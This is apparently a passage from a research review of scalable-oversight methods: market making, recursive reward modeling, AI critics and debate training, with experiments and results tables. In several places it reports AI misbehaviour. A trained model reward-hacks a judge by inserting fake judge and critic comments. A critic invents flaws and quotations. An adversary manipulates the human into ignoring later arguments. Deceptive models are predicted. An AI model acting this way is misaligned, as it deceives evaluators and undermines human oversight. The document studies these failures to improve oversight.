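Hubinger thought that citing M might let market making settle every problem that a computer can solve. It can at least reach EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. H asks about the state of a long computation after a certain step and checks M's answer against M's answers about the previous step. H can easily ask about even step 2¹⁰⁰, because the number has only 31 digits. But Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows that amplification can also reach EXP with nearly the same strategy. The extra power seems to come from H's trust in M's answers, which amplification also requires, and Adv is not needed for it.

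Another commenter thought debate could do just as well if one assumed that the debaters were right about every smaller question. Hubinger replied that the proof does not assume this about M, because each stage establishes it for the next. But the proof describes the limit of unlimited training, and the commenter was worried about what happens before then. Over 1,023 additions, even rare mistakes would accumulate. Adv might then cite a wrong answer, H would accept it, and training would penalize M for giving the correct sum.

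### Answers that support each other

The proof also requires each cited question to be smaller than the one it supports. Shah pointed out that Adv could argue in a circle, citing M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8 to show that 8 − 5 = 2, and citing M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2 to show that 2 + 5 = 8. Each argument is valid if the cited answer is right, so an M that gives both wrong answers is consistent. A person would notice this in simple arithmetic, so Shah asks readers to imagine much longer equations, where H can check the algebra connecting them but cannot check either equation directly.

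Hubinger replied that H could in principle accept only arguments that lead to smaller questions. Shah did not expect people to manage this in practice, and compared the claim to saying that H could in principle write down a perfect reward for everything H wants. People can easily tell which of two lists is shorter, but would find it much harder to tell whether "Will this policy raise wages?" is a smaller question than "Will this policy raise productivity?"

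Another commenter thought training might favor the truth anyway. A partly trained M is more likely to be right about simple cases, and H can take this into account. If M's total for all but the last number is 143 and the last number is 12, then 143 + 12 = 155 should convince H more than an answer found by subtracting from a longer list's total. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones. The commenter conceded that this is less natural where no case is obviously simpler. Shah also thought the circularity might not matter much, because most truths have many arguments in their favor and M would have to make matching mistakes in all of them. Both Shah and Hubinger wanted to see experiments.

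Amplification can fail in the same way. In another of Shah's examples, one person receives the question "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has no one left to ask and guesses 150, which becomes the answer. A longer chain would not help if everyone kept switching the question between addition and multiplication.

Debate is better protected against circular arguments because the debaters show the judge a whole path of claims, and an opponent can point out a short circle. Elizabeth Barnes also suggested that debaters give up some of their score each time they choose to recurse on a statement. The judge does not trust a claim unless both debaters agree on it or someone supports it with an argument that ends in something checkable.

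Suppose a dishonest debater says that 8 − 5 = 2, while the honest debater answers 3 and pays nothing. If the dishonest debater pays to continue, the argument alternates between 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 until the debate reaches its depth limit, and the dishonest debater loses. If neither pays, the judge sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither. The honest debater can break this tie by paying to give an argument that ends, such as taking five objects from a pile of eight and counting the rest. Barnes thought the rule would also work against arguments that go on forever without repeating, since an answer supported only by such an argument would lose to one supported by a finite argument.

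The rule does not directly apply to market making, because Adv can cite M's answer without showing what supports it. Hubinger suggested sometimes running the whole procedure on the cited question too. Adv could then correct 2 + 5 = 8 by counting, but only if it finds an argument that does not rely on the circular reasoning.

### A profit on every coin

Shah also doubted that training would settle on the right answer even without circles. Suppose 1,000 coins lie on a table and 480 of them show heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but H can look at only one at a time. H estimates the number of heads by counting the heads Adv has shown and assuming half of the other coins are heads.

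H's estimate starts at 500. If Adv shows a randomly chosen coin, the estimate moves to 500.5 or 499.5. M cannot predict which coin Adv will show, so its forecast moves by almost as much. Adv therefore receives a reward of nearly half a point at every step. If H sees ten coins in total, the final estimate must be between 495 and 505. M learns to forecast about 500, although it has access to the true number, 480.

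With few enough coins, Adv could show all of them and M could give the true count from the beginning, but Adv would then get no reward. It could do better by sometimes showing a coin and sometimes showing nothing, because M could not predict how much H would see. More generally, Shah suspected that there might be no stable outcome, because whenever M learned to predict H's final answer, Adv would have an incentive to switch to different arguments.

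Hubinger replied that an Adv that randomizes this way is not myopic in the required sense. Randomizing helps Adv only because M has learned from Adv's past behavior. A myopic Adv would treat M as fixed and choose whichever argument changes M's forecast most. Shah asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger answered that common reinforcement learning methods do not reward the wrong kind of planning but do not rule it out either, so developers would have to rely on oversight and cross-examination. Whether these would work was "still pretty unknown".

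Even a perfectly myopic Adv might not be enough to make market making converge to the truth. Once M's forecast is true and stops changing, Adv gets zero reward for every argument, including the ones that would lead H to the truth, so training no longer gives it an incentive to make them. If Adv stops making them, H's final answer changes, and M is trained to predict the new answer. Shah guessed that market making would not converge to the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data and computing power. Debate does not have this problem, because one debater's gain is the other's loss and training a debater against copies of itself can provably approach an equilibrium. Shah expected that amplification could also be proved to reach the right answer about the coins.

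### Settled opinions that are wrong

A forecast can also settle on a wrong answer because H stops listening. The commenter Ofer described an opening argument that changes H's opinion as much as possible and persuades H not to read anything further. In another commenter's version, H runs out of the room before seeing the later arguments. The forecast is then perfectly stable, and Adv earns the largest possible reward for its first step. Ofer noted that ordinary debate seems to have the same problem.

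Less extreme manipulation could work too. In Shah's example, H wants the sum of 100 numbers, and Adv says it picked two at random and got 20 and 30. The estimated sum is 100 × 25 = 2,500. In fact Adv picked two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. Hubinger answered that temporary confusion does no harm if a later argument can undo it, since M forecasts only H's final opinion. Shah replied that this works only if H has time to read all the necessary arguments.

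Some questions take much longer to settle than any in training. One commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still disagree about after centuries of argument. If training always stops after a fixed number of arguments, M might report whatever H happens to think at that point. Hubinger preferred to continue until the forecast stops changing, but could not say what M would then do with such a question. Hubinger guessed that current methods, if simply scaled up, would produce a deceptive model.

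### Prompted models in both roles

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes built a small version in 2024 to show that openly available language models could play the two roles. This version did not include the steps for training them.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *From Competition to Coordination*, using 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. They did not train the models either, but prompted each one to play both M and Adv. M stated a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Adv wrote a one-sentence argument to change that probability. M then gave a new judgment, and the process repeated until M had given ten judgments or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

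The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from M's first judgment to its last. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge. The last two tests in the table cover moral common sense and fairness.

| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
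| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Gho and colleagues report an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on the justice test, but this average leaves out the smallest model, which gained 2.5 points.

Results varied widely around these averages. The average Llama gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from the largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three gained about 1 point on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and two of the GPT models got worse on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones cannot use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results for TruthfulQA roughly fit this pattern: the smallest model lost 1.5 points, the 8-billion-parameter model gained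 13.7, and the largest gained 5.7.

Some of the gain may not come from Adv. M had up to ten chances to answer, and Gho and colleagues compared its last answer only with its first. A fairer comparison would also let M reconsider several times without seeing any arguments. They report that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, but they do not describe how they ran the debates. Their stopping rule also counts probabilities of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 as settled, even though M has changed its answer from no to yes.

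The experiment did not test the main ideas in the proposal. No human took part, so M gave its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. The prompt told Adv not to make anything up, and Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith and left deceptive adversaries for later work. Adv also never cited M's answers to smaller questions. The results therefore give some evidence that criticism can improve a model's answers, but they do not show whether training would converge, whether people would end up with correct beliefs, or whether decomposition would help or lead to circular reasoning.

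### Paying for better decisions

Hubinger also described a version for open-ended questions. M assigns a probability to every answer H might write, and Adv receives a larger reward when M's old forecast poorly predicts its new one. Adv is still rewarded for any change, good or bad.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea to any decision whose possible outcomes H can value. Copies of one model take turns offering information, and after each piece, H notes which option now looks best. At the end, H uses all the information to estimate how much each piece improved the decision. The copy that supplied the piece receives that amount minus the cost of the information.

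They illustrate the problem with an evaluator, H, who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A claim raises this to 40%, but additional context would lower it to 20%. H's forecasts earn a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. If H pays for the claim immediately, the claim appears to improve the expected score by 0.31. The claim and the context together appear to improve it by only 0.04, so a model that knows both would leave out the context.

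Under the new rule, H waits until the end, when the best estimate is 20%. The claim moved the forecast from 10% to 40%, which is farther from 20% by this score, so it earns −0.05. The context moved the forecast from 40% to 20% and earns +0.09. In Hubinger's scheme, a claim that moved M's forecast from 10% to 40% would earn 0.3 even if another argument corrected it immediately.

The rule also works with more than two options. Suppose H can eat raw beans, rice or boiled beans. After learning all the facts, H would value them at −100, 5 and 10, but without any advice H would choose the raw beans. The warning that raw beans are toxic changes the choice to rice and earns 105. The information that boiling removes the toxins then changes it to boiled beans and earns another 5. These values are invented, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a similar example to show why H needs to remember everything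 while making the final choice. If H used the information about boiling only to decide whether to buy the warning, and then forgot it, H would choose rice.

They prove that in equilibrium the first copy offers a piece of information that no later copy can profitably challenge, so the later copies stay silent. Among all such pieces, it offers the one that H finds most valuable after reading it. The number of copies has to be unlimited, because a fixed group could collude to increase its total reward.

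The result does not guarantee that H makes the right decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example with two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. H initially prefers the option worth 0. A true argument would change H's mind, but a cheap objection would change it back, and answering the objection would cost 100. No copy would pay 100 to improve the decision by 1, so none offers the true argument. This resembles obfuscation, where an honest debater can lose because defending a correct argument takes too much work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the correct information, but a bound of 100 is of little use when H can lose at most 1.

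## Recursive reward modeling with critics

Recursive reward modeling trains assistants to help people rate results. It relies on those ratings, whereas market making rewards an AI for changing a forecast of what a person will believe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks whose results people can't evaluate alone, such as writing machine code or running a corporate network.

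In ordinary reward modeling, people rate some of an AI's outputs and a reward model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then learns from the reward model's scores, so people don't have to rate every output, but the reward model also learns people's mistakes.

### Splitting the evaluation

Recursive reward modeling splits up the evaluation of an answer, whereas amplification splits up the question. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, an AI writes a fantasy novel and a person has to judge it, which would normally mean reading the whole book. Assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. None of them writes any of the novel, so the AI that does can use any flashes of insight it has.

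The training goes in steps:

1. People train a first AI, A₁, on a task whose results they can evaluate unaided.
2. A₁ helps people evaluate the results of a harder task, and their ratings train A₂.
3. A₂ helps people evaluate the results of a still harder task, and so on.

Recursive reward modeling assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Each assistant's task must also be simpler and narrower than the work it helps evaluate, so that people can judge the assistance more easily than the work. For example, most educated people could summarize a novel's plot, but few could write a good novel.

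Leike and colleagues note that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. They expect it to hold again if the AI has to explain its answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case, in which evaluating a plan to limit climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about climate change. The assistance is then no easier to judge than the plan, and the questions can become circular, as they can in market making.

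### Three levels of a research paper

Another of Leike and colleagues' examples is an AI that runs experiments and writes research papers, with a second AI that reviews them. With some invented details, three levels could look like this:

| AI | Its task | How a person judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Answers small questions about data files | Counts or calculates by hand |
| A₂ | Writes critical reviews of papers | Asks A₁ to check what the review claims |
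| A₃ | Runs experiments and writes papers | Reads A₂'s review |

Suppose A₃ writes a paper reporting that an app helps people sleep 40 minutes longer on average. A₂ objects that the average leaves out 30 of the 100 people who began the trial, because they stopped using the app. The person judging the paper has no time to go through the data, so they ask A₁ how many people began the trial and how many are in the average. A₁ answers 100 and 70, which confirms the objection. If the other 30 slept no longer than before, the average gain across all 100 was 28 minutes.

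The person gives the paper a low rating, which trains A₃, and gives the review a high rating, which trains A₂. The person can rely on A₁ because it learned to count by training on files small enough for people to check.

A₂ is a critic here, but it could also have been an assistant that summarized the paper or explained its statistics. An accurate summary might have just repeated the figure of 40 minutes. A critic is useful because it is rewarded for finding what is wrong with that figure.

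### Missing checks and growing errors

The list of things to evaluate has to be complete. Leike and colleagues warn that if people forget one aspect of the work, the new AI may optimize it in an arbitrary direction. For instance, if nobody checks where the sleep data came from, A₃ could earn high ratings by making up a trial in which nobody dropped out.

Leike and colleagues suggest adding a critic to recursive reward modeling. One AI proposes how to split up the evaluation, and another points out what the proposal omits. The critic can catch aspects that the decomposition misses, but only if it thinks of them and the human evaluator agrees that they matter. Feedback could also come from later events, such as whether another trial finds the same effect.

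Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from level to level. If A₁ miscounts, a person may reject a correct objection, and A₂ may learn to stop raising such objections. A₃ can then leave people out of its averages without losing any reward. As a hypothetical example, suppose A₁ is wrong 2% of the time. After five more levels, the error rate would be about 15% if each level multiplied it by 1.5, or about 0.06% if each level halved it.

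Training could reduce errors by using several assistants or by rewarding some for finding the others' mistakes. If this kept errors small, one could argue by induction that each level is safe because the level below it is. But people would do a smaller share of the work at each higher level, so they would depend more on that argument being right.

### From book summaries to critiques

An early experiment used decomposition without a critic. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarize short passages of a book and then summarize the summaries until only one was left. They fixed the decomposition in advance and started training on the short passages. A person could judge a higher-level summary against the summaries below it without reading the book.

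Summarizing each chapter and then summarizing those summaries split up both the task and its evaluation, and made feedback on whole books practical. But if the model left an important clue out of its summary of chapter 2 because the clue seemed trivial, someone judging the final summary against the chapter summaries could not notice the omission, while a critic with access to the full text might.

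Saunders and colleagues tested such critics the following year on shorter texts. They trained a model at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to write down flaws in summaries. In one example, the model criticized a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom, because the kingdom was in a video game. People then looked for as many flaws as they could find in other summaries, and those given eight of the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than those working alone.

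People could have reported more flaws simply because they accepted false ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and later judge whether each reported flaw was real.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
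| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The extra reports were therefore about as reliable as the others. But even with help, people missed the planted flaw more than half the time, on a task that took them up to ten minutes.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

The same model could also judge whether a summary had any flaw, without naming one. Saunders and colleagues compared this ability with its ability to write critiques. They had the model write two summaries, then chose the better one using either its yes-or-no judgments or its written critiques, with people deciding how serious the flaws were. The yes-or-no judgments led to better choices, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

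The assistant A₂ might be able to tell that a paper is bad without giving the person anything to check. This is a problem for recursive reward modeling, because the person can act only on what an assistant writes.

The gap may not be entirely due to unstated knowledge about flaws. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the style of a writer who often makes mistakes. The gap also depended on the task. Choosing by written critiques worked better than choosing by the yes-or-no judgment for adding six-digit numbers and for a multiple-choice reading test.

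### Bugs found and bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead repeats a single list, so changing one changes them all. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code, and CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, learned from the rankings.

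CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs and contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

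predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized.

A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but raised more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

False alarms matter more when serious bugs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A critic flags 8 of those 10 and also 18 of the 90 sound programs. Only 8 of its 26 objections are correct, and a person who accepts them all will penalize 18 sound programs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms would produce the best AI after training, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive training run for each setting.

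Newer critics still report nonexistent flaws. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points raised only by AI reviewers, 18.2% were wrong.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem in one of these answers, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem.

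McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when another level would be appropriate or whether critique would work for further levels. If people can no longer distinguish real bugs from invented ones, they might need another level. But they may not notice, because a misleading critique of good work can look just like a good critique of bad work, as Saunders and colleagues warn.

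### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether further levels of critique help. Participants at every level had to answer multiple-choice questions. A first-level critic read two people's answers and reasoning before choosing. A second-level critic also read two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also read two second-level ones.

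In the first experiment, people filled every role. Thirty-two graduates worked on five tests of 64 questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No critique | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | not tested |
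| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | not tested |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | not tested |

Accuracy rose at every level, but later critics also benefit from more people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote at a lower level that took about the same total effort. A vote among first-level critics did as well as the second level in Chinese reading and came within about one percentage point in English reading and on the civil service exam. The third level beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, which is only about two questions out of 64.

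In the second experiment, Qwen models wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and people did only the last step. The questions were harder, and the models answered them better than the people could alone.

| Test and model | People alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
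| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI outputs they had just read. This is encouraging for oversight, but most of the improvement came at the first level. Accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four cases. The drops were one to three questions out of 64 and may be due to chance, as may several of the gains.

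Wen and colleagues also left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for measuring the effect of critique, but it removes the consistent mistakes that an overseer most needs to catch.

In the third experiment, AI models took every role. In most cases, their critiques brought little or no improvement over their first answers at any level. On difficult questions about common misconceptions, a small Gemma model's score rose from 24.7% to 40.0% at the first level, fell to 34.7% at the second, and recovered only to 37.3% at the third.

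### Judges who know the model's answer

At each level, a person still has to decide whether the assistant is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who know the AI's answer and know that it is usually correct. In their first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could question a model whose initial answer was right 75% of the time.

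Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting its initial answer. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They suspect that those people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models can answer more of the questions that people can.

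Half of the 192 people first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference overall, but these people were more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test.

The second study comes close to testing a decomposed evaluation. In it, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions and had about 20 minutes per question for online research. Everyone saw the AI's answer. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by the same AI, that could help them check the answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included a question that required looking up the exact meaning of the verb.

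The lists did not help people answer correctly, as those with them averaged 73% and those without them 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead to useful research. Yet whenever the AI was wrong, at least one question on its list could have pointed toward the right answer. People either did not follow the useful questions far enough or did not change their minds.

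Doing research even made people more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people trusted the conclusion more whenever they confirmed any of the claims leading to it. If only the last of an answer's five claims is false, someone who checks the first four will find four reasons to trust the answer. Some participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. Ten other people, who had no AI help, also averaged 73%.

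### Evidence without a verdict

Assistance worked better in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which asked people whether sentences from an AI's answers were accurate. An assistant split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among unaided people.

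Jain and colleagues gave people only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. People judged 71.3% of these correctly, and the assistant 60.5%. Combining people's judgments on these sentences with the assistant's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, which rose to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the assistant had found.

Showing people the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the assistant too much. Showing only the evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. So it may be safer for an assistant to find the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. A critic can't do this completely, because every criticism is itself a conclusion that something is wrong.

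The evidence also stopped helping people as they gained practice, and some of the more leading kinds of assistance made them worse at the task. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether an assistant helps, even if neither the assistant nor the task has changed.

### Critics who argue with each other

Another way to keep people from deferring to one AI is to let them hear a second AI argue against it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people, using little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI assigned to argue for one answer did not improve.

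This supports using critics on both sides, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Recursive reward modeling gives AI more and more of the evaluation, so an improvement in human judgment may not carry over to the levels where AI does most of the judging.

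People's prior beliefs also affect how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for skeptics, who had more false beliefs to correct.

An opponent can also mislead the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side tried to seem more convincing by using technical jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

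Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical jargon may have less effect. But training would also favor tricks that work, because a critic rewarded by a judge can learn which ones do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that critics learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Which mistakes a critic corrects

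Critics seem most useful when a person has missed a flaw but would recognize it if shown it. McAleese and colleagues thought that contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They ranked unfamiliarity with particular code libraries second and the difficulty of the bugs third. A critic can help with short reviews just by pointing to the right line, but it helps with an unfamiliar library only if the contractor can check its claims about that library.

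Critics tend to reinforce mistakes they share with the work they judge. Wen and colleagues measured this by recording whether the two answers or critiques an AI critic read were right. The table shows how often the critic then chose the right answer.

| Critic | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first level | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma, third level | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen, first level | 55.5% | 1.1% |
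| Qwen, third level | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When both were wrong, the critic almost always chose a wrong answer too. For Gemma, recovery was even less likely at the third level than at the first. More levels can settle a disagreement, but they can't be expected to find a mistake that all the lower levels share.

A shared critic may also make human judges' ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to establish an effect, but if the critique did make them converge, their agreement is weak evidence that the critique was right.

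Adding more AI critics may not restore variety to the critiques. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An AI and a human did so 5.1% of the time, so replacing one human reviewer with an AI kept nearly all of the variety, while using only AIs lost much of it.

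In the sleep app example, a second copy of A₂ would probably also object that 30 people are missing. If A₂ had learned to accept averages that leave out dropouts, the second copy would probably accept them too. Nobody would then ask A₁ to count, even though it would still count correctly.

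## Reinforcement learning with critics and debaters

When critics help people judge, a person still gives the verdict, but training a large model takes far more verdicts than people can give. Developers therefore often have another AI judge the outputs and provide the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce wrong outputs that the judge rates highly. A critic could prevent this by showing the judge the errors, but the critic could also learn to fool the judge.

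### A judge weaker than the model it trains

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests debate training on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticizes it. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes favor Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training updates Alice and Bob but not the judge.

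The team had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. The gain is small and is based on a comparison of only three runs without Bob and four with him.

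The difference after the peak was more important. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, her accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays safe if training continues past that point.

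Accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training, still below the run that used correct answers, and the team does not know why. One clue comes from a separate experiment in which they froze Alice and used the correct answers to reward Bob, who learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

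### The critic that won by writing more

In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. According to the team's post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if Bob wins no matter what Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on whether she is right.

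The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing Bob for going over. The limit also keeps him from explaining subtle errors in full. The team thinks Bob has a built-in advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

Even with the limit, Bob earned reward for persuading the judge of a flaw, whether or not it was real. He was prompted to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about things like whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

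The team accepts this because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defense attorney, who argues the case as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. This works as long as being right is Alice's best protection against his attacks. That seems to have held even when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them, but debate still kept Alice more accurate than training without a critic. Letting her reply to Bob restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge.

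The team came closest to testing decomposition in an experiment without Bob, where Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The team suspects that the format distracted her from the mathematics. This result is weak evidence against decomposition, because the judge still had to rate the whole solution and no opponent chose a step to dispute.

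### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, before any training, whether a critic makes the reward more accurate. A strong model solved a problem and then, as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same three researchers, added mathematics problems in June 2026.

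The table gives the judges' macro-F1, which averages their F1 scores for recognizing right answers and for recognizing wrong ones.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution alone | Solution and author's defense | Solution and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
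| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

One critique helped a lot in the first three rows, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it.

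Elasky and colleagues mostly compare debate with a defense by the solution's author, but in ordinary RLAIF the judge sees only the solution. For gpt-oss on mathematics, a full debate scored 0.746 and a defended solution scored 0.682, but the judge did as well with no arguments as it did with the full debate.

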